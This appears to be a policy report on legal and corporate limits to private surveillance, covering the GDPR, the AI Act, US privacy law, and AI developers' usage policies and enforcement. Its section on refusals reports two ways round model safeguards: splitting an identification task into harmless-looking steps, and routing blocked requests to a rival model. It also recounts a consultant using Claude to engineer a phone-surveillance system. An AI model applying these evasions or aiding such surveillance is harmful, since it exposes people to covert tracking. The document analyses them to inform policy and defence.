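In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It defines personal data as any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, and lists location data and online identifiers among the things that can identify someone. An association that holds its members' addresses and intends to match them to the file is therefore handling personal data, even if the broker called the file anonymous.

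The GDPR's duties fall mainly on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. A controller can be a person, a company, a public agency or any "other body", with no minimum size and no exemption for nonprofits. The association therefore has duties towards its 300 members and the other people in the file.

The leaders would have a poor defence if they tried to distance themselves by asking a few volunteers to do the matching and report back only in conversation. In a case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland, members who preached from door to door noted the names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances of people they visited, without telling them. The community allocated areas to preachers but did not necessarily see the notes. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A religious community, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses, is a controller*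 (2018), a community that organises, coordinates and encourages such work is a controller jointly with its members, even if it has no access to the data and never gave written instructions. The treaty clause that protects churches' autonomy did not change this. *Have You Found Jesus?*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, explains that the preachers are controllers too. The association's volunteers would therefore share the responsibility.

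### Can the volunteers claim a private hobby?

Under its household exemption, the GDPR does not apply to a natural person's "purely personal or household activity". The association cannot use this exemption, because an association is not a natural person. The volunteers could argue that it covers them because they did the work at home in their own time, but three rulings on an identical clause in the law that preceded the GDPR make that argument unlikely to succeed.

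In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, put up web pages about herself and 18 colleagues, with some of their phone numbers and a mention that one had injured her foot. She was fined about €450. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003) held that the foot injury counted as health data and that the pages fell outside the household exemption. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist*, the exemption did not apply because an unlimited number of people could read the pages.

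After unknown people had repeatedly attacked his family and broken their windows, František Ryneš put a camera on his house in the Czech Republic that also filmed the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. He did not publish the recordings. They helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom complained to the data protection office, which fined Ryneš. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014) that the exemption for personal or household activities does not cover a camera pointed from a private setting at a public space. The Court added that national judges should take into account his interest in protecting his family.

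The Finnish preachers lost on the same point. Freedom of religion protects preaching but does not make it a purely personal activity, as the passages in the EU fundamental rights agency's *CJEU Case C-25/17 / Judgment* show.

The association's volunteers look more like the preachers than like someone keeping an address book, because they act for an organisation and study thousands of strangers. Someone who acts alone has a better claim to the household exemption. For example, a man might pay for an AI-written dossier on his former wife and show it to nobody. Like the camera, though, the dossier records someone outside his household. None of the three rulings settles his case, and this kind of watcher may do the most harm to one person.

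### What would make the analysis lawful?

A controller needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data, and only consent and legitimate interests could plausibly help the association. Consent must be specific and informed, so a member who let a weather app use her location did not agree to let her congregation check whether she visited a clinic. The legitimate interests ground covers only processing that is necessary for the controller's interests, and it does not apply when the person's own interests or rights outweigh them. An association that had suffered an abuse scandal could claim a serious interest in protecting children, but it would have trouble showing that searching for adults in gay bars was necessary to protect them.

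Sensitive data needs more than a legal ground. The GDPR bans the processing of data that reveals religious beliefs, political opinions or trade union membership, and of data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) holds that this stronger protection also covers data that reveals such a fact only indirectly, through comparison or deduction. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of bodies that received public money to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online. A partner's name is not sensitive data by itself, but together with the official's own name it can reveal sexual orientation. The same reasoning applies if the association objects that it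 bought only coordinates and times, and no data about religion or sex.

This matters for AI because much of what AI adds to ordinary records is inference. The Court went further in a 2023 case brought by Meta, ruling that the ban applies whether or not the inference is correct. The member whose phone was wrongly matched to a bar therefore has the same protection as the one who was there. But on a broad reading, nearly everyone who holds long location trails may be processing sensitive data, whatever their purpose, because almost any such trail passes a church, a clinic or a party office.

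The association's best defence is an exception for nonprofits with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim. They may process sensitive data in the course of their legitimate activities, with appropriate safeguards, if the data concerns only their members, former members or regular contacts and stays inside the organisation. This allows a membership list, which necessarily reveals beliefs. It does not cover the bought file, because almost everyone in it is a stranger to the association. An association that bought records only about its own members would have a stronger argument, but it would still need a legal ground and would have to treat people fairly. A secret search seems unlikely to meet those requirements, although no court appears to have ruled on one.

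### Do the people in the file have to know?

A controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must normally tell that person within a month. It must say who it is, why it wants the data, which legal ground it relies on and where the data came from. The association would have to write to its members to say that it had bought their phone records and why.

The GDPR exempts a controller from informing people if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The association could use the first two exceptions for strangers whose names it does not know. It would surely argue the third for its members, since they would leave their phones at home if warned. Even then, the GDPR requires it to protect people's interests by other means, including by making the information publicly available, so a group cannot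 legally keep the whole project secret.

Anyone can also ask a controller what data it holds on them and who has received it, as the Norwegian reporter Martin Gundersen did when he traced his own location data. This works only for people who know whom to ask. The duty to notify would matter more to the association's members because it applies even if they suspect nothing, but it is the duty that a group with something to hide is most likely to ignore.

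### When does a watcher count as a journalist?

The GDPR requires each member state to write exemptions for journalism, and for academic, artistic and literary expression, where these are necessary to reconcile privacy with free expression. The exemptions therefore differ from one country to the next. In 2019, in a case about a man who had filmed officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube, the Court of Justice said that people outside the media can also process data for journalistic purposes if their aim is to give the public information, opinions or ideas.

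An association that keeps its list to itself cannot meet that test, because it tells the public nothing. If it published the names on a website, it could claim the exemption, and a court would have to decide whether exposing the members contributed to public debate. Publishing can therefore help a group claim the exemption even when it does more harm. The alternative would be to punish reporters for gathering data before they have decided what to print, which would have stopped the work of L'Echo and netzpolitik.org.

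### What could regulators do to the association?

The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but fines must be proportionate, so a regulator would not fine a body with one employee anything close to that. An order to stop the analysis and delete the file would probably matter more, as would compensation, which members could claim for distress as well as financial loss. A privacy organisation can bring complaints on their behalf.

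Some churches have their own data protection regulator. Churches that already applied comprehensive data protection rules when the GDPR came into force may keep those rules, provided they are consistent with the GDPR and an independent authority supervises the churches. Germany's large churches have such systems.

The GDPR also covers groups outside the EU that monitor people's behaviour inside it. It would apply to a Texan nonprofit that analysed data from phones in Paris, though a French regulator would struggle to collect a fine.

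### What does the AI Act add?

The AI Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The association is a deployer, and so are its volunteers if they act for it, but the man with the dossier on his former wife is not, because his use is personal.

A deployer has few duties in this case. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage to build or expand face-recognition databases. That ban is aimed at companies that scrape as Clearview did, and it does not obviously reach someone who only searches a database another firm built. The ban on live face recognition in public places covers only law enforcement, so it does not stop a church or a shop. The GDPR does restrict churches and shops, because it treats biometric data that identifies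 people as sensitive.

The Act also prohibits software that sorts people by their biometric data to deduce things such as religion or sexual orientation, but not software that deduces the same things from where a phone has been. It bans social scoring too, by private as well as public bodies, where a score based on someone's behaviour leads to unfair treatment in an unrelated setting. If the association ranked its members by their movements and expelled the lowest, a lawyer could argue that this was social scoring, but a plain list of who visited a clinic is probably not a score.

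Outside the bans, the Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Analysing location data to find out how members spend their evenings is not on the high-risk list. The GDPR, which barely mentions AI, provides nearly all the rules that apply in this case.

### Will the definition of personal data change?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice, which held that records in which a code replaces the name are not necessarily personal data in every case and for everyone.

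The change could help the companies that supply the association, but not the association itself, which can identify its members and sets out to do so. A broker that holds only advertising IDs and coordinates would argue that it does not know who owns the phones. That argument is weak, since the coordinates lead to a home address, but regulators might have to defeat it in court one company at a time.

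EU governments want to keep the present definition of personal data. They agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and added standards for replacing names with codes. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the EU's data protection authorities had also opposed the proposed new definition, which one of their heads said would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". As of 22 October the European Parliament had not settled its position, and final negotiations cannot start until it does. Because the governments and regulators oppose the new definition, it looks more likely to fail than to pass.

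Less noticed parts of the package could still weaken rules on how data is used. The Commission proposes letting organisations refuse or charge for access requests they judge abusive. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, reports a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the package would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

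### The same association in California

If the association moved to Los Angeles, it would fall outside California's main privacy law, the CCPA. The CCPA covers for-profit businesses that meet at least one of three tests: they have annual revenue above about $26.6 million; they buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californian consumers or households a year; or they make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. A nonprofit generally fails the profit condition, however many phones its data covers, and a private individual fails it too.

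Most small firms meet none of the three tests, but even a tiny firm can meet the second. A for-profit company with one employee that bought the same file would be covered if at least 100,000 of the phones belonged to Californians. The law can therefore cover a marketing startup but not a church that holds identical data.

A covered firm can still avoid the law's requirements for dossiers built from the open web, because the law excludes much publicly available information. Hall and Gorinstein caution in *Navigating California's Data Broker Requirements in 2026* that combining or enhancing public records may take them out of this exclusion. They leave open how far that goes, a large uncertainty for a business whose AI agent only combines public records.

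Some other states come closer to the European model. Colorado and Oregon apply their privacy laws to nonprofits, though generally only to those that handle data on more than a set number of residents, such as 100,000. At federal level, the FTC's authority over unfair practices is mostly limited to organisations that work for their own or their members' profit.

The Constitution does not fill the gap, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let federal prosecutors keep papers that private individuals had taken from a man's office, because no official had taken part in the theft. The rule still broadly holds. If the association found evidence of a crime in its file, it could give the evidence to the police, and a court would ask only whether the association had been acting as the government's agent. The *Carpenter* warrant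 requirement for a phone company's records does not apply when a church looks up data for itself.

### What American law leaves to the victim

A member who discovered the list could sue, and the best claim would be intrusion upon seclusion, a tort (civil wrong) that covers deliberate intrusion into someone's private affairs that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. It does not require publication, so it could cover a list that the leaders kept to themselves. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to find an intrusion when someone only observes what happens in public, and the association would add that it bought the records and tracked nobody. The member would reply that a month of movements reveals far more than a glimpse in the street, as the Supreme Court reasoned in *Carpenter*, a case about police. A judge could accept either argument.

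A second tort, public disclosure of private facts, applies only if the watcher tells the public at large, or close to it. Privately telling five church elders would usually not be enough. Defamation law, which was eventually used against the makers of *2000 Mules*, covers only false statements.

Religious bodies have an extra defence, because American courts avoid judging internal church discipline. In *Guinn v. Church of Christ of Collinsville* (1989), elders had denounced a woman to their congregation and to neighbouring churches for a sexual relationship. The Oklahoma Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the discipline while she belonged to the church, but not what the elders did after she had resigned. Members on the association's list might likewise have more rights once they leave.

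Stalking laws are criminal, so the victim doesn't have to pay for a lawsuit. They generally require a course of conduct aimed at a particular person that causes fear or serious distress. The federal version also covers people who use the internet to place someone under surveillance with intent to harass or intimidate. These laws fit the obsessive former husband once he makes himself known, but they fit the association badly, since its members feel no fear until they learn of the list, and its leaders would say they meant to help. Some states also have doxxing laws, which apply only when someone publishes personal details and usually require a harmful purpose or at least recklessness.

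Illinois has an unusually strong biometric privacy law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which binds any private "individual" or "association" as well as companies. They need a person's written release before they collect, buy or otherwise obtain a scan of that person's face. Anyone they wrong can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. In a 2022 settlement under the Act, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private organisations in the country access to its face database. The Act would cover an activist who ran protesters' faces through recognition software in Chicago, but it does not cover phone locations.

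The Fair Credit Reporting Act is one of the few laws that also bind buyers, who may obtain a report only for a purpose the Act lists. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of a report must tell the applicant. The Act might apply if the association bought a report on its administrator before deciding whether to dismiss her. It probably would not apply to reports on ordinary members, because a congregation's disapproval is not a decision about credit, insurance, work or housing.

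Washington state's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is the closest American equivalent to a rule on what the association did at the clinic. It forbids anyone, including churches, campaign groups and individuals, from using a virtual boundary around a health facility to identify or track people seeking care there, and victims can sue. The law would have been a serious obstacle to the anti-abortion advertising campaign at Planned Parenthood clinics. It is debatable whether searching an old location file amounts to setting such a boundary, and the ban does not cover bars or places of worship.

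### Sorrell and the right to use information

A legislature that wanted to write a broader rule on how data may be used would have to take account of *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies in Vermont were selling records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, with patients' names removed. Data firms such as IMS turned them into reports that helped drug companies' sales representatives decide which doctors to visit and what to tell them. Vermont banned selling these records for marketing, and banned drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented.

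The Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". The majority objected mainly that the law singled out one use and one kind of user. Researchers, insurers and the state could still use the same records, including to argue against expensive drugs. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent treated the law as ordinary regulation of commerce.

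*Sorrell* does not make every restriction on the use of data unconstitutional. Justice Kennedy suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger position if it had allowed disclosure only in a few narrow and well-justified circumstances, as federal law does for medical records. An appeals court had earlier upheld limits on a credit bureau's sale of marketing lists, partly because information about private individuals' finances is not a matter of public concern. In 2021, an Illinois judge rejected Clearview's free-speech argument for dismissing the biometric case against it.

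The case makes the narrowest rules risky. A law that barred anti-abortion groups from studying clinic visitors would target particular speakers and would almost certainly be struck down. A law that barred anyone from identifying clinic visitors, with few exceptions, would be easier to defend. A legislature worried about surveillance by one kind of group may therefore have to regulate everyone.

### Who falls through?

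| Watcher | European Union | United States | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | GDPR, with AI Act duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Fair Credit Reporting Act for outside reports, and some state workplace laws | In the US, an employer's own AI search on an applicant |
| Church | GDPR or equivalent church rules, with an exception for data on members | Mainly torts, which courts rarely apply to internal discipline | Secret use of bought data against members |
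| Campaign group | GDPR, with a possible journalism exemption | Defamation law and laws against voter intimidation; biometric law in Illinois | In the US, analysis that the group never publishes |
| Individual | Perhaps exempt from the GDPR, and not a deployer under the AI Act; national stalking laws | Stalking and doxxing laws | Watching that the victim does not notice |
| Criminal | GDPR and criminal law | Fraud, extortion and stalking law | Finding the offender, who may be abroad |

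In Europe, the gaps are mostly failures to detect violations, though the law itself may not fully apply to an individual who analyses the data. Gaps in the law are more common in the United States. This difference hardly matters for criminals, because a duty to send a privacy notice will not deter someone prepared to commit extortion.

### Proposals for a general use rule

The most ambitious American proposal was a discussion draft that Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio published in 2020. It would have forbidden anyone to collect, use or share more than a trivial amount of personal data, even with the person's consent, except for purposes it listed. People acting solely for personal reasons would have been exempt. The draft would probably have covered the association in Los Angeles, but not the man with the dossier. It never became law.

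Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has a narrower rule, which makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in de-identified data without the consent of whoever de-identified it. The rule applies to individuals as well as organisations. But a location broker could give its customers that consent, so a rule meant for bought data would have to require the consent of the people in the data.

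Journalists have good reason to be wary of both models. European reporters re-identified EU officials from a free data sample to show that it could expose them, and a simple ban on re-identification would have shielded the data trade from their investigation. British law has a defence for someone who acts with a view to publishing journalism and reasonably believes that the re-identification is in the public interest. The Pillar would say that it held that belief. An American ban would face a further obstacle, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) that a radio host who had played no part in illegally recording a phone call could broadcast it when it was about a matter of public concern.

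Having a court apply a public-interest test still seems better than exempting anyone who publishes, because that exemption would reward watchers for exposing people. The drawback is that a small newsroom might drop a good story because it could not afford the lawsuit.

Researchers raise a similar objection, because studies that tested how well AI agents can identify anonymous people had to identify some of them. British law protects people who test whether data is anonymous if they act in the public interest, do not intend to cause harm and report what they find promptly, within 72 hours where feasible. Li acted much as this defence requires, warning Anthropic about its interviews the day after their release.

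Deciding who counts as a researcher is harder. The GDPR gives research several privileges, such as permission to reuse data collected for another purpose, but its binding articles do not define research. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, points out that the Digital Omnibus would add the first such definition. True the Vote described its work on phone locations as research. A loose definition would give such groups an easy defence, while a strict one, such as one limited to universities, would exclude the independent researchers who often find the problems first. A condition on conduct, such as a ban on using the results against the people identified, would deal with True the Vote better than a test of who employs the researcher.

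A rule limiting how data is used could be applied to the association's list only after the list became known, whether because a volunteer talked, a member asked the right question or a reporter obtained a recording, as happened in Denver. A member in the EU could then complain to a regulator with the power to order the file's deletion, while a member in Los Angeles would need a lawyer willing to argue an untested claim.

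## Can AI developers and app platforms stop private surveillance?

The association in Los Angeles could keep its list of members secret for years, because no regulator has a reason to look. But if its AI agent runs on a commercial model, the company that operates the model can see the work as it happens. The company's own rules also apply equally to churches in California and Germany.

### What the developers forbid

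Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (version of 12 November 2026) forbids tracking people without their consent by monitoring their location, online activities, communications or associations. This includes tracking "through analysis of previously collected data", so the policy, unlike California's main privacy law, would cover the association's purchased file. The policy also bans unmasking anonymous people or compiling dossiers in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone. A customer who orders a dossier and claims to be checking a business partner would not obviously break that rule.

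OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply regardless of the customer's motive. Customers may not "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information" without authorisation. That wording might not cover a dossier made entirely from public pages, though OpenAI separately bans profiling people to infer sensitive attributes.

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, is much shorter. It bars use that "tracks or monitors people without their consent", and the use of personal data or biometrics without legally required consent. The second rule adds little where the law doesn't require consent.

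| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | No facial recognition | No face databases without consent, and no live biometric identification in public | No biometrics without legally required consent |
| Workers | No emotion inference except for medical or safety reasons; a qualified person must review decisions on hiring, pay or discipline, and the worker must know that AI was involved | No emotion inference at work, with the same exceptions; human review of high-stakes employment decisions | Human supervision of automated decisions that seriously harm someone's rights at work |
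| Governments | Tailored contracts for some customers | Approval needed for national security, intelligence and law enforcement | No separate rule |

Several of OpenAI's bans closely match prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, which OpenAI explains to customers in *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*. OpenAI applies its bans worldwide, so an employer in Texas that uses its models must follow a rule on emotion inference that Texas law doesn't impose. OpenAI's ban on live face recognition in public is wider than the Act's because it also applies to shops and churches.

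None of the three companies bans monitoring workers outright. Anthropic's main policy requires consent for tracking, but its help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which gives examples, forbids monitoring people "without notification or consent". An employer could meet the help page's standard by putting a notice in the staff handbook, but would struggle to show that staff who fear for their jobs had freely consented. Whether Anthropic allows most workplace monitoring that uses Claude probably depends on which wording it applies.

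OpenAI and Anthropic set different rules for campaign groups. OpenAI forbids using its services for political campaigning. Anthropic used to ban "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", but dropped that rule in November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). Campaigns that profile voters with Claude still may not track people covertly or infer political opinions from biometric data. Anthropic also exempts journalism, provided that nobody uses it for the banned purposes. The Pillar could have claimed that exemption for its report on Burrill, and Anthropic's staff, rather than a judge, would have decided whether it applied.

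### Do governments get different terms?

Governments can negotiate usage restrictions with AI developers, which few private customers can do. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions by contract to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it thinks the safeguards are adequate. It also runs programmes that give vetted customers more freedom in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but it lists none for surveillance.

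OpenAI forbids government security work without its review and approval, and its principles for such partnerships still rule out mass domestic surveillance. It can also grant exceptions to "specific partners" case by case. The wording does not limit these to governments, though the only example concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

AI threat models that concentrate on states are a poor guide to developers' usage policies, which apply mainly to private customers. Those policies formally allow an insurer less than an intelligence agency. But a developer that negotiates with a defence department, as Anthropic did before their dispute, knows a good deal about what that customer wants and almost nothing about why a small firm has uploaded a spreadsheet.

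### Refusals, monitoring and bans

Developers enforce their rules in three ways. The model can refuse a request, software can block an answer, and staff can act against the account. Anthropic used to act when it learned that a customer had broken the rules, but Rijo notes that since November it has needed only to suspect a violation. It can warn the customer, or slow, suspend or end their access. Enforcement can also involve collecting more personal data. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) describes an appeals process in which some people with flagged accounts may have to provide a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry.

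AI developers can find surveillance projects by monitoring how their models are used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some run by commercial spyware vendors, politically motivated individuals and suspected state groups. Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who relied on Claude to do most of the engineering for a system meant to cover 25 million phones. It could collect calls and texts, recognise a voice across different SIM cards and produce a dossier on any number without a warrant. Such a system would mainly interest a state, but a single private contractor was building it. Anthropic stopped him, but only after Claude had done much of the work.

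Anthropic calls these cases notable rather than typical, and its published totals of banned accounts do not separate surveillance from spam, fraud and other violations.

### How often do models refuse?

The best published figures cover requests to identify people by face or voice. In 2023 OpenAI held back face recognition from its first widely used image-reading model because some places require consent for biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*. When OpenAI released the model that September, it reported that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person in a photograph. In 2024 it reported that GPT-4o refused 98% of the requests to identify a speaker by voice that it was meant to refuse. Both figures come from the company's own tests of old models, in which the user openly asked for a name.

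Models refused much less often when the material was text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2024) asked models to infer personal details, such as where someone lived, from Reddit comments. Most models almost never refused. A Google model refused about a tenth of the requests, but apparently because the comments mentioned sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, not because the task was profiling.

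Lermen and colleagues openly asked an agent to identify the scientists in 33 of the Anthropic interviews, and 22 attempts produced no name. Their figure doesn't separate refusals from cases in which the agent searched and gave up, so the refusal rate was somewhere between zero and two-thirds. Li got past the safeguards by splitting the same job into harmless-looking tasks. The method worked similarly well in ordinary consumer chatbots, so it did not require programming skills. Nobody seems to have published a refusal rate for current models asked to identify or profile someone from text.

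Better refusals would help against people who ask bluntly, who may include many jealous ex-partners. They would help much less against anyone who splits the task into stages. Lermen and colleagues' method used summarising, searching and ranking, which office workers routinely ask chatbots to do, and the researchers write that they are "pessimistic" that developers can detect such misuse. Li adds that a model cannot verify why somebody wants an answer. For example, a librarian could reasonably ask it to "find the paper this scientist is describing".

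Monitoring an account over time should work better than judging each request separately, because 200 dossiers in a week form a pattern even if each looks innocent. But recruiters, fraud investigators and reporters produce similar patterns, and a company that bans on suspicion will ban some of them too. A customer can also split the work among several companies so that none of them sees all of it.

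When one AI model refuses a request, another may still carry it out. Anthropic's threat report includes a case from biology in which Claude blocked the most sensitive requests in a virus project. According to Basu, the researchers' platform sent those requests to a rival model with weaker safeguards.

### Models that nobody watches

A group that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers has no provider that could refuse requests, keep logs or close an account. Some of these models come with rules. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids processing or inferring sensitive information about people without the consents that the law requires, but Meta cannot see whether users comply.

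How much this matters depends on the task. Open-weight models did about as well as the best commercial ones in Wen and Li's test, so a private group would lose little by using them for that kind of search. In Iyyer's test, where models could not search the web, DeepSeek's model was far behind Claude. The developers of the strongest closed models therefore control some capabilities for now, but probably not the kind of web search that produced the $100 dossiers. An agent on an open-weight model still needs a search engine and websites to read, and the operators of those services can limit its access. Lermen and colleagues suggest that sites cap how fast anyone can download users' posts, detect scraping and restrict bulk exports.

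### Phones, app stores and advertising auctions

Phone makers can limit how much location data reaches brokers. In 2019 Apple stopped iPhone apps from asking for constant location access in their first request and began reminding people which apps were tracking their location in the background. A few months later Location Sciences, a firm that checks location data for advertisers, reported that background data had fallen by about two-thirds. The firm works in the market it was measuring, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

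Since April 2021 Apple has also required apps to ask permission before reading the advertising ID. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change. Apps could no longer read the ID without permission, which made individuals harder to track. But the apps contained about as much tracking code as before, and a few had begun to identify phones by other characteristics, against Apple's rules.

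The change seems to have reduced financial fraud. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) compared American postcode areas with more and fewer iPhone users, and estimated that a 10% higher share of iPhone users led to roughly 3% fewer complaints of financial fraud after the change. This fits the Epsilon case, in which fraudsters bought lists of likely victims. However, the estimate relies on differences between places, and many victims never complain.

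Google has done less on Android. Users have been able to delete the ID since late 2021, but it stays on unless they do. In 2022 Google proposed new advertising tools that would work without such IDs, and in October 2025 it abandoned most of them. The Belgian samples from 2025 show that the data trade has survived both companies' changes.

App stores can also ban particular tracking code. In December 2020, weeks after the report that the US military had bought data from a Muslim prayer app, Apple and Google told developers to remove code from X-Mode, a broker that had collected such data. Google later banned code from Predicio, one of the firms in the chain that Gundersen traced. Such bans can cut off a supplier within weeks, but no one appears to have measured how much location data they kept off the market. They also miss data that leaves through advertising code, which a store can hardly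 ban without removing most free apps.

Advertising exchanges have the weakest record, since Mobilewalla allegedly kept data from auctions it lost despite their ban. An exchange could avoid relying on bidders' honesty by making every location less precise before sending it to them. Advertisers would pay less for the ad space, which is presumably why exchanges still share precise coordinates.

### Face-search companies

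Clearview AI began with private customers. Before most people had heard of the company, the New York supermarket owner John Catsimatidis saw his daughter having dinner with a man and used the app to identify him. Records that BuzzFeed News obtained in 2020 showed that people at more than 2,200 organisations had used the app, including staff at Macy's, Walmart and Bank of America. That May, facing lawsuits, the company said it would cancel the accounts of private customers.

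The American Civil Liberties Union's 2022 settlement with Clearview, under Illinois's biometric law, made this restriction permanent, with narrow exceptions. The settlement did not bind other face-search companies. In 2025, another company announced that its own software had identified the masked protester in New York.

PimEyes, a face-search website, is open to anyone for about $30 a month. Its terms allow people to search only for themselves, but in 2022 a New York Times reporter searched for a dozen colleagues, with their permission, and found photographs of every one. In 2023 PimEyes began blocking searches for children's faces and said it had banned more than 200 accounts for making them. It has published no similar figure for searches for adults, who make up nearly all the targets of this kind of surveillance.

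### Compared with the law

Companies can act much faster than courts and regulators. Apple and Google acted against X-Mode in December 2020, and the FTC announced its order against the company in January 2024. Andrews's case over *2000 Mules* took almost four years. Company rules are also easier to enforce across borders. When the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, the company replied that it was not subject to EU law. Anthropic can cut off a Dutch customer's access to Claude under its own rules, whether or not EU law applies to that customer.

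But a company can withdraw its own rules whenever it likes. Google's 2018 AI principles included a promise not to build surveillance technology that violated international norms, and the company deleted it in February 2025. Anthropic's rule on campaign targeting lasted until November 2026. Clearview, by contrast, cannot choose to reopen its database to American shops, because a legal settlement prevents it. Of these controls, that settlement limits private surveillance most firmly, and it exists because Illinois passed a law that lets people sue.

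The law can also occasionally compensate the people watched. In a separate case against Clearview, a judge approved a settlement in March 2025 that gave people in its database a claim to 23% of the company's value. No usage policy offers anything similar. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers appeal against enforcement, but neither company's policy commits it to telling someone that a customer has compiled a dossier on them, even after it has found the dossier and closed the account.
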